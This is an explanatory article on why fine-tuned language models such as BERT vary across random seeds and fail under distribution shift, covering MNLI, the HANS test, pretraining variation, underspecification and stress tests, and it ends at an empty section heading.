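# How fine-tuned language models vary and fail when their inputs change

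## What can vary when a fine-tuned model meets new inputs?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on examples of a particular task or behaviour. With enough examples, the model usually does well on new inputs of the same kind. It may still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from its training examples, for instance when users phrase a question differently or write about another subject. Another model trained by the same procedure may fail on different inputs, or not fail at all. Machine learning researchers study these failures as problems of generalisation, robustness and distribution shift.

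### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the held-out score

Many experiments on the subject use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding text. This pretraining requires no human labelling. For fine-tuning, they added a new output layer and trained all the weights, old and new, on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud processor and produced a separate model for each task.

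Training on labelled examples is now called supervised fine-tuning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which uses a reward signal to guide the model.

Developers test a fine-tuned model on labelled data that they set aside before fine-tuning. If they split the data at random, the held-out examples are in-distribution (ID), meaning they are drawn from the same source and in the same way as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) examples come from a different source. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) points out that standard test sets in language processing contain only ID examples.

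An ID score estimates only the model's average error on new cases from the same population as the test data. The textbook chapter *Generalization* describes this quantity as the error on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for this inference. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them; they must be independent samples from one fixed distribution; and there must be enough of them.

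An ID score is an average, so it can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. If one input in a thousand has a certain form, a model that gets every such input wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point. That loss is too small to notice, but the failure matters a great deal if the model later serves people who write in that form all the time.

For current models, the test often exists before the training data does. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, describe a cycle in which someone publishes a hard benchmark, models do badly on it, and developers then collect or generate training material that resembles it. The training that follows pretraining now uses hundreds of billions of tokens (word pieces) and covers many tasks at once, but Hassid and colleagues argue that the training data is still close to the test, much as in the old random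 split. To support this, they trained models only on fine-tuning data for mathematics or programming, with no pretraining. One with 7 billion parameters still scored 43% on a 2024 mathematics competition, although the makers of the training data had removed questions that closely resembled the benchmark problems. Pretrained models did 8 to 20% better, so pretraining does help. The experiment also covers only two subjects, whereas developers train on many tasks together, partly in the hope of wider generalisation. Still, it shows that training on similar problems can contribute a lot to a good benchmark score.

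### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels in a model's training data and those in the data it is later used on. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its label and *p*(*x*, *y*) for how often each pair occurs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when *p*(*x*, *y*) is the same as in training. Since *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*), a shift can be a change in the inputs, *p*(*x*), or in the relation between input and label, *p*(*y*|*x*). *p*(*x*, *y*) also equals *p*(*y*) *p*(*x*|*y*), which is more useful when the labels have changed in frequency.

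Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. It also describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored extremely well on held-out samples from the same collection.

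Label shift is a change in how common each label is, with no change in what the inputs for each label look like. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but because it was very rare during training, the detector labels too many doubtful cases "healthy", so the true rate may well be above 5%.

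Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Even a model that learned well from software reviews will get the mascara review wrong.

Researchers use different names for these shifts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for the mascara case, which most others call "concept shift". Tamang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" and include inputs from a class absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

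No model can be right under every possible shift. If people swapped the meanings of "cat" and "dog", a classifier that had labeled every cat and dog picture correctly would now get every one wrong, even though the pictures were the same. Covariate shift is the fairest test of whether a model has learned its task, because the inputs change but the task does not. Most test sets that researchers build to detect when language models rely on shortcuts use this kind of shift. Their inputs are unusual, but a person who understands the task can still answer them.

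### Natural language inference and MNLI

Several of the main experiments use one task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, short for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference. McCoy and colleagues give these examples from it:

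| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The last pair is neutral because someone who lives in Carrollton may have a house there or may rent a flat.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from existing texts and paid 387 people to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, so the labels are about equally common. The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a shortage of data does not easily explain later failures. For the development and test sets, four more people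 labelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual labels matched the official one 88.7% of the time.

MNLI also contains a mild distribution shift. The training pairs come from five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. Half of the test pairs come from these genres (the "matched" set) and half from five others, including fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 commission (the "mismatched" set). Devlin and colleagues report that the smaller version of BERT scored 84.6% on the matched half and 83.4% on the mismatched half, a drop of only 1.2 points. OOD inputs do not always cause trouble, and the label "OOD" alone is not enough to predict how much they will cause.

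### Four sources of variation

Two scores may differ because of the training run, the input condition, the random sampling of the answer or the choice of test questions. Experiments often don't separate these causes.

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it yields one model. Several parts of a run are random, and a number called the random seed controls them. When BERT is fine-tuned, the new output layer starts with random weights, and the training examples arrive in random order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied these two elements separately, using 25 seeds for each and running every combination, which made 625 runs on each of three tasks. Only 2,048 of the larger BERT's 340 million parameters started at random; the rest came from pretraining. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and also varied only the output layer's initial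 weights and the order of examples, so any difference between their models comes from those two things.

The input condition covers everything about how a question reaches the model, including its source, wording, layout and typing errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces or stray characters. They then separated the variation in a model's correctness due to some questions being harder than others from the variation due to changes in the form of the same question. Changes in form accounted for up to half of the variation. Since they ran each model only once per condition, that share may include some randomness in the answers and is best read as an upper limit.

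A classifier such as BERT computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, so random sampling hardly arises. A chatbot usually picks each next word piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to this sampling alone. A researcher who tries two prompts once each can easily mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

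Even when a model and its answers are fixed, a different but equally good set of test questions would give a different score, because the test set is finite. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. With a different draw of 100 questions, the number of right answers would typically change by about 5, so the two-question lead is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

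Fine-tuning runs can also differ in their test scores partly because of which examples the test set happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for the smaller and the larger BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation for an unlimited test set from the same distribution was only 0.21. Most of the spread therefore came from runs that happened to suit the examples in the test set, and picking the runs with the best validation scores gained almost nothing on the test set. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread reflected real differences in quality between runs.

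Wang counts training seeds, prompt formatting and the sampling of answers together as "prediction noise". This is convenient for comparing two models on a benchmark, but separating these sources of variation matters more to someone about to deploy a model, because each has to be reduced in a different way. Asking a model the same question many times averages out the sampling, and a longer test narrows the uncertainty about its score, but neither shows what another training run would have produced.

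### A lower average and a wider spread

A shift can lower the runs' average score, spread their scores further apart, or both. In an invented example, a team fine-tunes the same pretrained model three times with different seeds, and every run scores 84% ID. The table shows two possible outcomes on shifted inputs.

| Invented case | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
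| No spread | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The mean falls by 24 points in both cases. With no spread, the score is the same whichever run the team deploys, and training again with a fourth seed would probably give another 60%. To improve the score, the team has to change the data or the method. With a wide spread, the choice of run can change the score by up to 40 points, and the team can't use the ID scores to choose. But the three runs include a good model, which the team could find by testing on shifted inputs. Readers couldn't tell the two cases apart if a paper reported only the mean or only one run.

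Runs with equal scores can also behave differently. Three runs that each score 60% may fail on the same inputs or on quite different ones, and if the failures differ, a user who gets answers from two of the runs would notice.

A drop in the models' mean score and a spread in their scores tend to have different causes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that scored as well as possible there would use them. All such models would do worse when the marks were missing, which would lower the mean. A spread suggests underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that do equally well ID but behave differently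 elsewhere. A real failure can involve both a lower mean and a spread.

D'Amour and colleagues say that such a procedure returns an "arbitrarily chosen" model. By this they mean that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs from its training score, even though that behaviour has a cause. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the 100 BERT runs on MNLI into models that make some use of syntax and models that treat a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good solutions with worse ones in between. Someone could in principle have worked out from the weights which runs would fail on sentences where word order matters, but not from the MNLI scores, which were nearly identical.

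## Do identically trained models agree on unfamiliar inputs?

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, which they kept out of training, but between 0% and 66% on one simple kind of sentence pair from a test called HANS.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test whether models solve natural language inference with shortcuts, which they called heuristics. They suspected three, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise.

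| Heuristic | The premise is taken to entail | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
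| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

These shortcuts work well on MNLI. In its training set, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise in 2,158 pairs labeled "entailment" and 261 pairs with another label. A model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs gets about nine in ten right, and its mistakes affect less than a tenth of a percent of the training set. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

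For each of the three heuristics in HANS, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Each set of five templates is a category, and each template is a subcategory, so HANS has six categories. It combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so a random guess between "entailment" and "non-entailment" is right half the time.

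They also tried to make the test fair. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd. When a verb's grammar mattered, the verb appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test needed. The test keeps MNLI's task and most of its vocabulary, and mainly changes how often word overlap misleads.

Their own BERT model scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as the one with the doctors and the lawyer above, and 39% on pairs that required it to handle "and" correctly. They had only one run, so they couldn't tell whether these scores were typical of BERT.

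### The spread among 100 runs

The 100 later runs gave these accuracies on the six categories:

| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, heuristic right | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Subsequence, heuristic right | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Constituent, heuristic right | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, heuristic wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
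| Subsequence, heuristic wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, heuristic wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Most of the variation between runs came from lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic is wrong. All the runs did badly on subsequence pairs where the heuristic is wrong, so a new seed would probably not have helped there.

The subcategories vary more than the category averages suggest. Within the lexical overlap category, accuracy on subject-object swaps averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. On premises with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. On passives, every run scored between 0% and 4%. One subcategory of the constituent pairs also varied widely, with accuracy from 14% to 70% when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word like "unless".

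The single run from 2019 was therefore at the bottom of the range on swaps. With a different seed, the same experiment could have given 66%, and a reader might have concluded that BERT could tell subjects from objects fairly well. The choice of test questions can't explain the gap, because with 1,000 pairs it would typically move a score by less than 2 points.

Still, 66% is only moderately better than guessing. A team that trained 100 models and kept the one that did best on swaps would have a model that got a third of them wrong, so choosing among runs helps only if at least one has learned the task.

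On MNLI itself, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the development examples on average, a share called their consistency. Two models that each got an independent, random 16% of the examples wrong would agree on at most 73%, so the runs were mostly making the same mistakes. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on another 526, together 72% of the set. Some of the 526 have doubtful official labels. Others require world knowledge, such as the difference between nodding and shaking one's head.

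### Earlier experiments on artificial tasks

Two experiments from 2018 had already found large differences between seeds in small recurrent networks with no pretraining. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from a set assigned to that symbol. The 100,000 training strings were 5 to 10 symbols long and never contained the same symbol twice. A network that had learned the rule could apply it to any string, so Weber et al. also tested the networks on strings with repeated symbols and strings of other lengths.

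| Test strings | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.85% | 0.03 | 99.73% | 99.88% |
| Repeated symbols | 86.67% | 13.39 | 45.70% | 99.85% |
| Shorter (1–4 symbols) | 64.36% | 18.61 | 32.80% | 96.35% |
| Longer (11–15 symbols) | 32.09% | 20.63 | 0.15% | 97.60% |

No run was good at everything. The run with the highest score on long strings had the lowest score on repeated symbols, and across the 50 runs the two scores correlated at −0.71. A developer who picked a run for its handling of long strings would probably have got one that handled repetition worse. The scores still varied between runs even though Weber and colleagues had tuned two of the training settings on strings unlike the training data.

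In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) looked for training runs that produced networks able to combine skills. Their networks learned eight lookup tables, each of which turns any string of three binary digits into another, and the 64 ways of applying one table after another. For each combination, the researchers held back two of the eight possible inputs. Most networks mastered the inputs they had seen, but average accuracy on the held-back inputs was only 19.6% over 50,000 runs, with about 2% of runs scoring above 80%.

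Liška and colleagues then tested whether the successful runs had started from good weights. They retrained 1,000 times from one of the best starting points and 1,000 times from one of the worst, with similar results. The order of the tasks and weight updates apparently determined which networks succeeded. This may not hold for BERT, because *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* found that both the output layer's initial weights and the order of examples matter there.

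Both tasks were artificial, and the experimenters deliberately kept certain inputs out of training. McCoy and colleagues found a similar spread with a network pretrained on billions of words and then trained on ordinary English not chosen to mislead models.

### Variation from pretraining

McCoy and colleagues started all their runs from the same pretrained weights. They guessed that the models would differ even more if the pretraining were repeated too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) ran the pretraining 25 times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. They then compared how often two fine-tuned models agreed when they came from the same pretrained model and when they came from different ones.

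| Test examples | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, heuristics wrong | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The pretraining seed made some difference on MNLI and nearly twice as much on the HANS examples where the heuristics fail. Accuracy on those examples ranged over nearly 20 points across seeds. D'Amour and colleagues had also seen large differences between repeated pretrainings of one architecture.

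The effect extends beyond syntax. Sellam and colleagues trained models to identify whom a pronoun refers to and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was about 63% whatever the pretraining seed. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link each occupation with one gender and the job's actual gender split in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, so models with similar accuracy differed widely in bias. Training the pronoun classifier caused some of this variation, but they attribute most of it to pretraining.

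A much larger experiment suggests that pretraining can matter more than fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 runs that differ only in their pretraining seed. After fine-tuning, the median run reached 89% accuracy on in-distribution inputs, but only 15 of the 278 generalised well to out-of-distribution inputs. Runs that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task just as well as runs that did. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, did little to identify the runs that would generalise. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss generalised well, about as many as you would expect in a random tenth of the runs.

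The same experiment fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with a different data order each time. Models that were clearly good or clearly bad stayed that way, and only those near the boundary depended much on the fine-tuning seed. If BERT behaves the same way, its public weights may be near such a boundary for lexical overlap and far from it for passives, which would explain why new fine-tuning seeds changed so much in the first case and so little in the second. Nobody has tested that explanation here. Either way, a team that downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it repeatedly sees only part of the possible variation.

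### Artificial and natural test sentences

The spread may come from the test more than from the models, because HANS contains sentences that few people would write, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found some support for this in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They trained eight kinds of model with ten seeds each, on MNLI and a similar dataset called SNLI, and tested them on twelve special test sets for natural language inference. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets, for the smaller BERT and the larger RoBERTa. RoBERTa has BERT's design but learned from about ten times as much text.

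| Test set | BERT, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.7% (0.24) | 90.0% (0.17) |
| Quantities, real-world text | 60.3% (0.63) | 66.1% (0.55) |
| Quantities, artificial text | 39.4% (3.29) | 58.3% (4.13) |
| HANS, all examples | 62.3% (1.51) | 75.9% (0.99) |

Two of the sets test reasoning with numbers, and scores varied five to eight times as much on the artificial one as on the other. The figure for HANS is small compared with McCoy and colleagues' 12 points because it averages over all six categories, and scores in most of them vary little.

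To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a test score into two parts. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy on *N* examples is the average of the *C*ᵢ, and its variance across seeds is

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ).

The first sum measures how much the answers to single examples change from run to run, and the second measures whether those answers change together. If the examples are independent, gains on some cancel losses on others and the second sum is about zero. If a thousand examples come from one template, a run tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong, so the overall score varies more between runs.

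If examples had changed independently, BERT's standard deviation on HANS would have been only 0.10 points, but it was 1.51. On MNLI, it would have been 0.18 and was 0.24. Nearly all the extra variation on HANS therefore came from examples changing together. Sellam and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Two runs with the same pretraining seed disagreed on similar shares of examples, 7.8% on HANS and 6.4% on MNLI, but the disagreements on MNLI largely cancelled out.

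The objection that HANS is artificial is therefore partly right, because a test made from a few templates gives a wider spread of scores than a varied test does. But a steady score on varied text can still hide changes in individual answers, and real inputs can be repetitive too. If a company processes thousands of forms that all phrase a condition with "unless", its results may depend on the seed much as HANS scores do.

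Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the runs had stopped training at a bad point. They used 80% of each special test set to choose the best point in training and measured accuracy on the rest. For BERT on HANS, this raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% but barely lowered the standard deviation, from 1.57 to 1.51. On several other sets, the standard deviation rose.

### Newer and larger models

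A model with a higher average score can still have more variable scores. The larger version of RoBERTa had a higher mean than the smaller version of BERT on all four sets in the table, but its scores on artificial questions about quantities were more spread out. However, BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and have far fewer parameters than current chatbots.

Some recent results still come from these older models. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds to judge which of two arguments is more convincing. On one dataset of 11,650 pairs, mean accuracy was 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points. That is a larger spread than on the most variable HANS category. But they split the data randomly, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the test was in-distribution.

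The most likely explanation is that some runs failed to learn the task. Three runs at 0.50, the score expected from guessing, and seven at 0.78 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. Gong and colleagues did not search for better training settings, which might have prevented such failures. Their result is a good reason to distrust a single fine-tuning run, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Such a large ID spread is also not typical. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found large differences between seeds on some standard tasks and almost none on others.

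There is less evidence for models with billions of parameters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The existing comparisons often use three seeds. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used three seeds and 30 tasks and found negligible median differences between seeds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but it tested the model on the tasks it was trained for.

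*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then tested it on other subjects. The table gives the scores before training and after 20 and 160 training steps, with the standard deviation across three seeds in brackets.

| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 160 |
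|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 (0.6) | 48.2 (0.4) |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 (0.9) | 51.7 (0.9) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 (0.5) | 61.7 (1.6) |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 94.4 | 49.8 (1.8) | 88.6 (0.6) |

The average scores changed a great deal, but the three runs stayed close together. All three became much worse at programming early in training and then better than before, and all ended with lower truthfulness scores than the original model. A developer who had trained just one would have had a fair picture of both changes.

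This is the best evidence here that large models can behave consistently across training runs on out-of-distribution inputs, but it has two limits. If one run in ten behaved very differently, a sample of three runs would include no such run 73% of the time. The tests are also broad collections of questions, so differences between runs on individual items can cancel out in the overall score, as they did on MNLI. The BERT runs also looked consistent until McCoy and colleagues scored the subject-object swaps separately.

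Even small differences between seeds could make a new training method look better than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated training runs with the same data and settings. The seed changed only the order of examples and the initial weights of LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model. The tested models always chose the most probable next word, so sampling answers added no variation. The variance between training runs was still about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report as their margin of error.

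Safety tests have shown a wider spread in at least one newer model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, scored on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Every combination produced more harmful answers than the original model. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, even though the answers were generated without random sampling.

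The Llama result partly answers the objection that BERT is old, since it shows a visible spread in a newer chat model on a task unrelated to syntax. Much larger models may not vary as widely. The Qwen model was 14 times the size and steadier, but its training data and tests were also different, so size may not be the reason.

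## Why does the training data leave behaviour on new inputs undecided?

When many different models make equally few errors on the training data, the data doesn't determine which one a team gets. The result then depends on details such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this underspecification is a key reason models with good test scores behave badly in real use.

### Underspecified and structural failures

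A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models whose average error on in-distribution (ID) inputs is within a negligible margin of the lowest possible. It returns one of these models, but their ID scores are too close to predict which one.

A large *S* is harmless if all its members give the same answers on every input, as two networks with different weights sometimes do. It is a problem when the members agree on ID inputs but differ on others. *S* may then contain a model that handles the new inputs well, while the procedure returns one that doesn't.

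Some failures have a different cause. In the skin-lesion system described earlier, every model in *S* would rely on the surgeons' ink marks, so every run would fail in the same way when the marks are missing. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because a good ID score conflicts with the behaviour people want. In an underspecified failure, by contrast, a model could behave well on the new inputs without lowering its ID score.

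### An example with two features

A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In every training example *x*₂ equals *x*₁, and the right answer *y* also equals *x*₁. The squared error on an example is therefore

(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − *y*)² = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² *x*₁².

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes this zero, so the data determine their sum but not the individual weights.

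Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from some pair of weights and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to the slope of the error. The slope is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)*x*₁² for *w*₁ and 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)*x*₁*x*₂ for *w*₂. These slopes are equal because *x*₁ = *x*₂, so each step adds the same amount to both weights and *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes. If this difference starts at *d*, training ends at *w*₁ = (1 + *d*)/2 and *w*₂ = (1 − *d*)/2.

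Now suppose that the model meets inputs where *x*₂ = −*x*₁, while *y* still equals *x*₁. Its prediction becomes (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*x*₁. Since *w*₁ = 1 − *w*₂, the squared error is 4*w*₂²*x*₁². For *x*₁ = 1, where the right answer is 1, three starting points give these results:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Training error | Prediction after the shift | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
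| (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | −0.6 | 2.56 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A million more examples with *x*₁ = *x*₂ would not determine the weights, because each would still push both equally. A single example in which the two features differ would be enough, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both kinds of example, and gradient descent would reach them from any start. If the labels were noisy, it would take a few such examples.

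The last row of the table shows that repeated runs can agree even when the data leave the solution undecided. If every run started at (0, 0), all of them would end at (0.5, 0.5) and make the same error after the shift. The shared starting point would cause this agreement, but someone who looked only at the runs might conclude that the data had forced the solution.

The example becomes a structural failure if *x*₁ contains random measurement error in training while *x*₂ equals *y* exactly. Only the weights (0, 1) then minimise the training error, and every run reaches them wherever it starts. If *x*₂ later changes sign, every run predicts −1 where the right answer is 1, so training again with another seed can't help.

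D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. With *β* = 0.2 per day and *D* = 10 days, infections grow by about 0.1 per day, and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2 gives the same growth. In the standard model, however, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Epidemiologists resolve this by measuring *D* separately in patients.

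### Stress tests and the language experiments

Since in-distribution data can't distinguish the models in *S*, the required behaviour has to be checked directly. D'Amour and colleagues call such a check a stress test and describe three kinds.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and scores a model on each one. In one study, ten models trained to recognise skin conditions were scored by patients' skin type. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did. Some of these groups were small, though, and the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type, which had 798 images.

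A shifted test measures average performance on data from another distribution. Ten models that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. HANS, with its misleading word overlap, is also a shifted test.

A contrastive test changes one input in a controlled way and compares the outputs. For example, a tester can replace "man" with "woman" in a sentence and see whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. This can reveal a dependence on the changed detail that an average over many inputs would hide.

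For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, changing only the random seeds. The tasks included rating how similar two sentences are and deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers used contrastive tests to measure how strongly each of the 100 models per task linked occupations with gender. In the similarity task, for instance, they compared a sentence about a doctor with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. A model with no gender association would rate the two pairs as equally similar. They then correlated each model's associations with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

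| Task | ID score across 100 models | Correlation with employment figures | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (agreement with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

The models' in-distribution (ID) scores hardly varied, but their reliance on gender did, and the more accurate models were not reliably more or less biased. If this had been a structural failure, where good accuracy requires gender stereotypes, no accurate model would have had weak stereotypes.

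The pronoun models also clustered by pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues later measured this effect with their 25 pretrainings of BERT. They averaged the gender correlation over the five fine-tuning runs from each pretraining. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five copies on MNLI, again 20 times each. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test set. The team then tested them on HANS and eleven other stress tests, which used altered MNLI pairs and other items with spelling errors, pointless additions such as "and true is true", or questions about quantities. On nine of the twelve tests, the rank correlation with the MNLI score was below 0.2. The main exceptions were the two tests with spelling errors, at about 0.4. Scores on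 different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a team could learn almost nothing about a run's HANS score from its spelling-error score.

In a last experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, the five pretrained copies differed by up to 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which had different sizes, designs and training data. A ranking of those designs based on one copy of each might therefore reflect random seeds rather than the designs themselves.

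D'Amour and colleagues point out that these experiments probably understate the problem. The experiments mostly changed only the seed, but developers also make arbitrary choices of batch size, learning rate and optimisation method, and each of these could lead to other members of *S*.

### Models trained to differ

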